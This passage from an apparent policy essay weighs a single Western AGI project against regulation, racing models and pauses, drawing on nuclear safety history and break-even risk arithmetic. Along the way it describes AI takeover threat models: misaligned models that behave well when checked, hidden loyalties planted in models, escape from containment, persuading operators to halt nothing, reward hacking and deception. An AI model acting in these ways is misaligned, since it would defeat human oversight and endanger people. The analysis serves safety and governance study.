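The United States had adopted none of these forms by early December 2026. Its involvement was mostly voluntary supervision. The executive order Trump signed in June lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process.

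Three days after signing the order, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but very little control. It could also discourage regulation, because a rule that slowed the companies would lower the value of the public's shares.

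In October, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The White House Accord adds internal teams and outside auditors. Its six signatories also promised a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December and aim to convene independent board committees by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

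Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control. Both pieces are mainly about who should hold power over AI. Changing the owner would do little about misalignment if the same engineers kept training models in the same way at the same speed.

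### Would one project race less?

The most careful analysis of merging AI projects into one is Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Hadshar and Davidson first consider how a merger would affect the race to build it.

A single project would have no domestic rival to beat. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and because regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

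Customers can recognise an unreliable product much more easily than a misaligned model that behaves well whenever someone is checking. The hope that regulation would slow the race has also gone largely unmet since 2024. As of 2026, no binding federal rule limits how fast American companies develop AI.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American companies' computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause before it built a dangerous system. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also respond by pooling its own computing power or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

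Suppose the United States is six months ahead. Pooling lets it finish three months sooner, but China responds by speeding up and finishes four months sooner. The lead shrinks to five months, and both countries reach the dangerous stage earlier. If China gained only one month, the lead would grow to eight.

A longer lead helps only if the project uses it. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that had created a project to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was intolerable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, so the public might never get to debate that choice.

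### Is one project easier to protect?

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project might have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing a merged project's weights, but a 33% chance against each of three separate companies because it has to split its effort. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To bring that down to the merged project's 50%, each company would have to reduce its own risk to about 21%.

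Hadshar and Davidson think a government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it. They conclude that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to attack a merged project. Theft by either matters for loss of control because it could put a misaligned model in the hands of people who monitor it less.

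### The concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no American competitor with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, partly because the President would have limited time for each company.

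In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. For example, it could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or faction. A single project could probably conceal such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts would examine the model.

A coup of this kind is misuse, not loss of control, because the people behind it would control the AI. But the same lack of outside scrutiny could also hide a model's mistaken aims. If a misaligned system escaped, there might be no equally capable system elsewhere to help contain it. A merger could therefore raise both E and the risk of dictatorship.

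A state monopoly on the largest training runs would avoid some of this. In the version Hadshar and Davidson describe, the central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which could adapt them and compete to sell access. Other rules could bar the project from lobbying, advertising or buying media companies. But these limits depend on policy. A powerful state project might lose nothing if it stopped sharing its models, unlike a company, which loses customers when it stops selling good products.

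Hadshar and Davidson say it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and tentatively judge it "probably net bad". They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, so they give more weight to the danger of dictatorship than someone more worried about AI takeover would. They would reconsider if regulation were very unlikely to restrain the companies, or if only a merged project could be secure enough. Both conditions look more plausible after 2026, given the lack of federal rules and the July break-in. But in 2026 the Pentagon also retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That is a reason to worry about what the government would do with its own project if no one else were in a position to refuse.

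### Another draw from the urn

The strongest objection to their conclusion is that every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy civilisation. Here, some balls are aligned AI systems and others are misaligned. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few balls as possible and study each one before drawing again.

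If attack is easier than defence, an aligned AI system that arrived three months before a misaligned one might not be able to protect everyone in time. A system trying to harm people might need only one engineered disease, or credible threats against a few important officials, while defenders would have to prevent every attempt.

Suppose each project has a 10% chance of losing control, and that part of this risk may come from mistakes the projects share. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, r the chance that any one project fails for reasons of its own, and n the number of projects. Then:

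P(at least one loss of control) = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − r)ⁿ

Every project in the table has a 10% risk when considered alone. With independent failures, q is zero and r is 10%. In the half-shared column, q is 5% and r is about 5.3%. In the mostly shared column, q is 9% and r is about 1.1%.

| Projects | Independent failures | Half shared | Mostly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 11% |
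| 3 | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 14% |

If three companies fail independently, replacing them with one state project would reduce the risk even if that project were twice as dangerous as each company. If their failures are mostly shared, the merger would increase the risk if the state project's risk rose above 12%. The argument for merging therefore depends heavily on how different the companies' mistakes are and on whether the state would be at least as careful as the companies.

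The evidence on the first point is mixed. Every leading developer had an incident in internal deployment in 2026, and all of them rely on reinforcement learning, which suggests shared causes. But in the experiments on cheating that spreads between agents, models from different developers behaved very differently.

The number of projects is also only a rough measure of how many times developers risk losing control of a model. One project that builds ten generations of models in a hurry could take more risks than three companies that each build one. Merging projects helps most if the merged project then trains fewer dangerous models, and a regulator with the power to block training runs could achieve that reduction without a merger.

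People who favor having several projects reply that one good project might save the rest. It could find a reliable alignment method and share it, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make everyone slow down. Suppose any project has a 40% chance of learning how to align its AI, independent of the others. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 1%. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but much worse if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

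Shared methods would bring both figures closer to 40%. Companies might also refuse to share a valuable discovery, or very few people might be able to judge whether it worked. Still, the optimistic case is fairly strong while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, because researchers can learn from failures and share the lessons. It weakens as a single misaligned system becomes able to do irreversible damage.

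### A model of the race

The urn argument treats each project's risk as fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how much risk each team would choose to take. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

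score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

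s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| Teams | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
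| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger here because teams can see when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader can act safely only if it is well ahead of the second team, so it takes more risks in a close race. When enmity between teams is high, it is usually safer for each team to know only its own capability, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

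Reducing hostility between teams lowers the risk a great deal. With three teams, reducing hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the three risks to 0%, 25% and 32%. Adding teams can also lower the risk in one situation, when teams know only their own capability and skill (weighted by µ) matters a lot. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.

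Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. In their model, however, full precautions remove all danger, so a team with no rival would choose perfect safety. The model covers the danger of rushing but leaves out the possibility that nobody knows how to align the system. A merged project would still face any danger that remained.

People seem to respond to competition in roughly this way. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. A game is only weak evidence of how a company or a ministry would behave, but it suggests that a lagging developer deserves at least as much attention as the leader.

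Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a similar idea to today's companies. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing to spend on making AI more capable. It gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the market, but counts only its own share of the catastrophic risk. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while a single decision-maker acting for all three would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points.

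The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The risk is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If one rule set the pace for every laboratory, the risk would fall to 6% and the dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18. If only one of three laboratories slowed to that pace, the risk would still be 57%.

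These figures show how strong the incentive to race could be, but they support a state project less than they seem to. The risk would be 6% only if the laboratories used just 0.06% of their computing for capability research, and a government that founded a project to beat China would be unlikely to accept that. If the common rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%. A binding rule on separate companies would produce the same results in this model as a merger, without concentrating power. Gan notes that the White House Accord is not such a rule, because it sets no limit on speed.

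The two models give different results for openness because laboratories share different information in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, laboratories learn only how capable their rivals are, which makes the race more dangerous because a laboratory that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every capability finding immediately would slow down as much as under a common rule, because they would gain little by hurrying if their rivals received each discovery. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the discoveries.

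Rivals might slow down without merging or being required to by law, but perhaps only early on. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms that are tied both pause while their AI is somewhat above the safe level of capability, but race once it far exceeds that level.

### Are states more careful builders?

Tabarrok expects governments to neglect safety because voters rarely reward it. History offers some support for that, though also a good counterexample.

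The American nuclear weapons programme was careless with its workers and neighbours. The Hanford plant in Washington State released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, mostly in the 1940s, compared with fewer than 20 from the Three Mile Island accident. In 1949 Hanford's operators released thousands of curies on purpose, in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and the public did not find out until 1986. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

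In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Yet no American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. The weapons programme took that risk seriously and improved its safety devices over time, while treating pollution and illness as acceptable.

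The Soviet biological weapons programme was worse. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work on them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started production without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

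Externally regulated civilian industries have often done better. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and a separate regulator can ground aircraft. But outside regulation can also be weak. In 1984, gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

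The US Navy is the best example of a state handling a dangerous technology carefully. It has operated reactors at sea since the 1950s and reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. One office is responsible for its reactors from design to disposal, under a director who serves for eight years. The crews also live within metres of the reactors, which gives them an unusually direct interest in safety.

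These cases can't show that ownership by itself causes accidents. The weapons programmes were rushed and had dangerous purposes, and the people running them accepted risks that no airline would. Secrecy probably hides some state accidents, which makes the state record look better than it is. Anyone could also pick other examples. Airliners and bombs are also limited as comparisons because they don't try to evade their operators, as an advanced AI might.

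Comparisons within one technology are more useful. American power companies had to satisfy an outside regulator and put their reactors inside strong containment buildings. Hanford's last plutonium reactor also generated electricity, but it had no such building. The government shut it down after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. For decades the weapons plants had largely regulated their own nuclear safety. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee them, but it could only make recommendations.

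The record gives reason to doubt that a state would be more careful just because it doesn't need to make a profit. A secret AI project with a deadline and no outside regulator would be more like Hanford than like the Navy's reactor program.

### Safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise, but describes how an American project could be made safer. The first priority would be to keep measuring how hard alignment is. Researchers would track problems such as reward hacking and deception, check whether the solutions still work as models grow, and regularly forecast whether they will be able to align a superhuman system before the project builds one. If they don't expect to, leaders should stop before it is built. Unlike a race to a fixed goal, such a project could change its goal in response to evidence about alignment.

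Warnings would have to reach leaders quickly. Technical teams would report at least every few months, whenever the project increased its effective computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as a warning sign. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up for urgent threats. In that system's first year, the time to get critical information to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

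The project would also need formal checkpoints before training, after pre-training, before internal use, and before a model gets new permissions. At each one, the technical team would have to get its safety case approved by a supermajority of a board of civilian experts. This would cover internal deployment much better than current laws do. A single project could also apply the same limits to all its work without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

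These checkpoints face the problem Westover raised, that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The project would then have to stop until the research was done, perhaps while China caught up. If its leaders weren't willing to stop, the checkpoints would become a formality.

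### Who could stop it?

Under this plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. One designated person would carry out the request and would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not talk them out of it. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only for a short time. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the idea to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

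It is harder to ensure that leaders would listen to warnings when stopping would set the project back. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and NASA launched. The proposed project would therefore give dissenters an independent panel, a right of appeal, legal protection against retaliation and a representative who could raise their concerns without naming them.

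The President could also order an immediate halt. But a President who had promised to beat China might be the most determined to continue, and could pressure the board to approve a dangerous run. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding legal authority. Congress could also try to protect board members from dismissal, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections since *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020.

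Large secret projects can continue after the original reason for them has gone. The United States started building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

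Congress could in principle stop a project by refusing to pay for it, but its members would have to know what they were paying for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the plant at Hanford. The Secretary of War asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945, less than four months before he used the bomb. A law creating an AI project could prevent a repeat by requiring that selected members of Congress and their technical experts receive the alignment assessments as soon as the board does. It could also release the money in stages, so the project would run out of funds at each checkpoint unless Congress voted to continue.

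## How does the estimated danger change the best strategy?

A policy that looks sensible to someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 80% may look reckless to someone who puts it at 10%. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem in April 2024, in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. Ngo wrote that people with these two estimates had been natural allies until recently, but that the regulation the more worried group considers sufficient might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Ngo wasn't sure how likely this was, but thought it might be likely enough to end the alliance.

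Suppose a policy would remove all the risk from AI but create a 15% risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% would expect the policy to lower the total risk by 65 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect the policy to raise the total by five.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that surgeons operate on a patient who seems likely to die without treatment, even though surgery often goes badly. He also asked which proposals Ngo had in mind. Kokotajlo's own proposals ranged from public reporting to a single United Nations project for all AGI research, in which member nations would vote on each major training run. People who put the danger at 10% and people who put it at 80% could easily agree on public reporting but disagree about the UN project. Another commenter recommended forming alliances around shared policies instead of a shared level of alarm.

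### The 0.7-point test

In the same discussion, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the gap between 10% and 80% matters a lot to anyone who gives substantial weight to people alive today. Advanced AI might cure many diseases, so delaying it would let some people die whom it could have saved. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic. To benefit people alive now, a one-year pause would therefore have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for people mostly concerned with helping present humans.

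Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett disagreed about how easily a pause would exceed the 0.7-point threshold. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a ten-point improvement would have to remove nearly all of it. He thought a pause could plausibly exceed the threshold, but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would help.

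The figure depends on several assumptions:

- AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If it prevented only half, the bar would be 0.35 points.
- A catastrophe would kill everyone. If an AI takeover killed half of humanity, a pause would have to cut takeover risk by 1.4 points.
- Every death counts equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, they would gain fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would lose. The bar would then be lower.
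- Delay has no other costs, such as lost income or a longer wait for protection from other disasters.
- Future generations don't count.

The bar also falls as the danger rises, because an AI system that kills everyone saves nobody. Someone who dies during the pause loses only the chance that AI would have gone well:

required cut in risk = 0.7 points × (1 − risk after the pause)

That is about 0.6 points if the remaining risk is 10%, but only 0.14 points if it is 80%.

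Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every two years, a one-year pause is worthwhile above a baseline risk of about 2.4%. If halving the risk takes ten years, that threshold rises to about 10%. Matthew Barnett's own risk estimate is close to the second threshold, so his doubts about the mechanism could determine whether a pause is worthwhile by his estimate.

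### A break-even calculation

The same test can compare strategies once it includes the new dangers each might create. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

net benefit = (baseline risk × share removed) − new risk created − 0.7 points per year of delay

The baseline is the risk of an AI catastrophe if governments do nothing. Suppose that rules for private developers remove 20% of the baseline and add one percentage point of new risk, while a central state project removes 40% and adds five points, and that each causes a one-year delay.

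| Baseline risk | Net benefit of rules | Net benefit of a state project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.7 points | −3.7 points |
| 10% | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 20% | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| 40% | +6.3 | +10.3 |
| 80% | +14.3 | +26.3 |

Doing nothing is best when the baseline risk is below 8.5%, rules are best from there to 20%, and the project is best above 20%. Each threshold is an option's added downsides divided by the additional share of the baseline risk it removes. Rules have downsides totaling 1.7 points and remove a fifth of the risk, so their threshold is 1.7 ÷ 0.2, or 8.5%. The project's downsides are four points greater than those of rules, and it removes another fifth, so its threshold is 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20%.

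Small changes in how much new risk the rules create move these thresholds a long way. If the rules created none, they would be worthwhile when the estimated danger is above 3.5%. If they created two percentage points, the threshold would be 13.5%. Two people who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about policy because one trusts the government less.

The state project's advantage over rules comes entirely from removing an extra 20% of the risk. If the state is no better at alignment than regulated companies, both strategies remove 20%, and the project is four points worse than rules at every level of danger. If the state is no better than unregulated companies, and achieves nothing with the extra year, the project removes no risk and loses 5.7 points whether the baseline is 5% or 95%. A high estimate of the danger therefore supports a state project only if there is some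 reason to think that the state would do the work better.

The new risk may also depend on how well the project succeeds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that better alignment can make catastrophic misuse easier, because nobody can reliably use a misaligned AGI to set up a dictatorship. Suppose the leaders of a state project would abuse an aligned system 5% of the time. With a baseline of 10%, the project leaves a 6% risk of misalignment, so the risk of abuse is 5% of the other 94%, or 4.7%. With a baseline of 80%, it leaves a 48% risk of misalignment, and the risk of abuse is 2.6%. Concentrated power is therefore a stronger objection for people who, like Hadshar and Davidson, consider a misalignment catastrophe unlikely.

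### Why more danger can weaken the case for modest rules

In the table above, rules always remove a fifth of the risk, so their value rises steadily with the estimated danger. In practice, the share they remove probably depends on how hard alignment is. There is little risk to remove if alignment is easy, and a year of extra research makes almost no difference if it is extremely hard.

The next example keeps the same rules and adds a ten-year international halt. The halt creates ten points of new risk, for instance because the agreement might collapse or its enforcement might become oppressive. The delay does harm equal to another seven points.

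| Difficulty of alignment | Baseline risk | Share removed by rules | Net benefit of rules | Share removed by halt | Net benefit of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 50% | −0.7 points | 90% | −15.2 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 20% | +4.3 | 60% | +1.0 |
| Very hard | 90% | 1% | −0.8 | 40% | +19.0 |

Modest rules are worthwhile only in the middle row. Someone whose estimate of the danger rises from 30% to 90% because alignment looks harder should switch from supporting these rules to supporting a halt, unless the rules would make a halt easier to arrange later.

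However, the reason for a high estimate matters as much as its size. Someone might put the risk at 60% because developers are careless about security and monitoring, but believe that a careful developer would probably keep control of its AI. In that case, ordinary rules could remove much of the risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives this view some support, since better isolation of the agents might have prevented it.

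### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects the danger to depend heavily on how much governments and companies are willing to do about it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans and a fifth situation with almost no effort to reduce the danger.

| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
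|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | Spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | Secures a lead of one to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands work over to AI quickly |
| D | A small team inside a company | Uses limited computing power to reduce the worst risks |
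| E | Almost nobody | Concerned people try to build political support |

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, a difference of 68 points. On Matthew Barnett's test, ordinary deaths during a ten-year delay would offset about seven of those points. If these estimates are even roughly right, people alive today would gain a lot from a decade of delay. But a world with close international cooperation would probably also have more careful companies and better-informed officials, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

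Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which give company staff and leaders a central role. A much safer plan is of little use if nobody will adopt it, and even the AI Futures Project thinks its own Plan A is unlikely. But the estimates also justify some work on an agreement, because each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan E to Plan A cuts takeover risk by 0.68 points, roughly the reduction needed to justify a year's delay.

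Plan C needs no new law, but it depends on an unusual company. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a responsible company that is in the lead and whose managers would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. A government could make this more likely without running the company, for example by helping to protect its models from theft so that the company keeps its lead long enough to use it.

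Kokotajlo's current position shows how a high baseline risk can justify a long delay. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. He expects the AI Futures Project's plan to lower the risk to 15%, a drop of at least 35 percentage points from a baseline above 50%. Deaths during a ten-year delay would offset about 7 of those points, leaving a gain of about 28. With a baseline of 10%, the same delay would have to remove 70% of the risk to break even.

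### A halt or a national project?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on technical governance at MIRI, are among the most worried. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compare four scenarios by how much danger each would leave and argue for an international halt.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
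| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They give the national project the same rating for loss of control as light regulation. This resembles the case in which the state is no better at alignment, so a higher estimate of the danger doesn't make the project a better choice. The project would reduce misuse by giving fewer people access to advanced AI, but they expect it to race for global dominance and make war more likely.

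Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for such a project: keeping its lead, keeping AI from terrorists, avoiding war, overcoming technical limits, avoiding misalignment, turning its lead into a decisive advantage, and preventing an authoritarian takeover at home. If the project had an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. Some failures would be harmless, since a project that hit a technical limit might build nothing dangerous. But failing to avoid misalignment or a major war could be catastrophic.

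The sabotage scenario could slow AI development even if countries don't trust each other much. It requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would last.

Their ratings are broad judgements, and the rating for a halt assumes that countries manage to impose one. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, that a halt would delay the benefits of AI, and that it is not a complete strategy, because someone would eventually have to decide how to resume. Their nearer goal is an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if governments decide to. Less worried people have more reason to accept this goal than a halt, because building the switch would require much less sacrifice than using it.

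### Choosing without a trusted estimate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because these estimates have no sound basis. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, meaning a better ability to absorb and respond to whatever goes wrong. Their measures include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because the restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

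Resilience is a good choice when the danger is low, because its small burden then matters more than the large risks it doesn't address. It also works well for harms that a society can repair, but it offers less protection from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. That assumption looks less safe now that AI does a growing share of AI research inside the leading companies.

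In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock take the possibility of rapid change more seriously but still oppose heavy regulation for now. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and that governments will eventually have to regulate it but need a long time to learn how. They would start with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure information-sharing between allies, and the capacity to test models before release. They would also let regulators update legal definitions without a new statute. They aim to put almost no burden on AI companies and have taxpayers bear most of the cost.

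The earlier example shows what such preparation might be worth. Suppose a government thinks the baseline risk is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. If it acts now, the average gain is 2.8 points from rules and 3.3 from a state project. If it first learned which estimate was right, it would do nothing at 5% and start the project at 40%, for an average gain of about 5.2 points.

Waiting is therefore better, but only if the government can still act once it knows how great the danger is. If the chance of learning this too late is more than about 36%, it should act now. Trained inspectors, audited computing records and legal powers all reduce that chance. A government that has none of these and faces forecasts of fully automated AI research in 2027 would have a weak case for waiting.

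### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The 0.7-point test leaves out the money that AI could make for people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to include it. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by g a year but brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. A society should keep using it as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Society should therefore stop immediately if the annual risk is 2%, but at an annual risk of 1% it should continue until v reaches 10, which happens as people get richer because life becomes more valuable relative to extra income.

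How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a billionaire still gains a lot from becoming twice as rich. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit. With a yearly risk of 1%, the results are:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
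|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up". The other model avoids having to choose a yearly risk by treating extinction as a single gamble when society adopts AI. If U is total expected wellbeing, the highest acceptable risk is:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

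| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because people soon have nearly everything that money can give them. Longer life is worth a much larger risk. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are changes in the chance of dying. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and thinks γ is 2 should therefore reject an AI system that only makes people rich, but accept one that also halves the death rate.

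This conclusion assumes that the only choice is whether to use AI at its present level of danger. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. Houlden extended the model to pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best overall answer. In the corrected results, a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

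### When should superintelligence arrive?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes timing the central question, and considers only the interests of people alive today. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it went well, it might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

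(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

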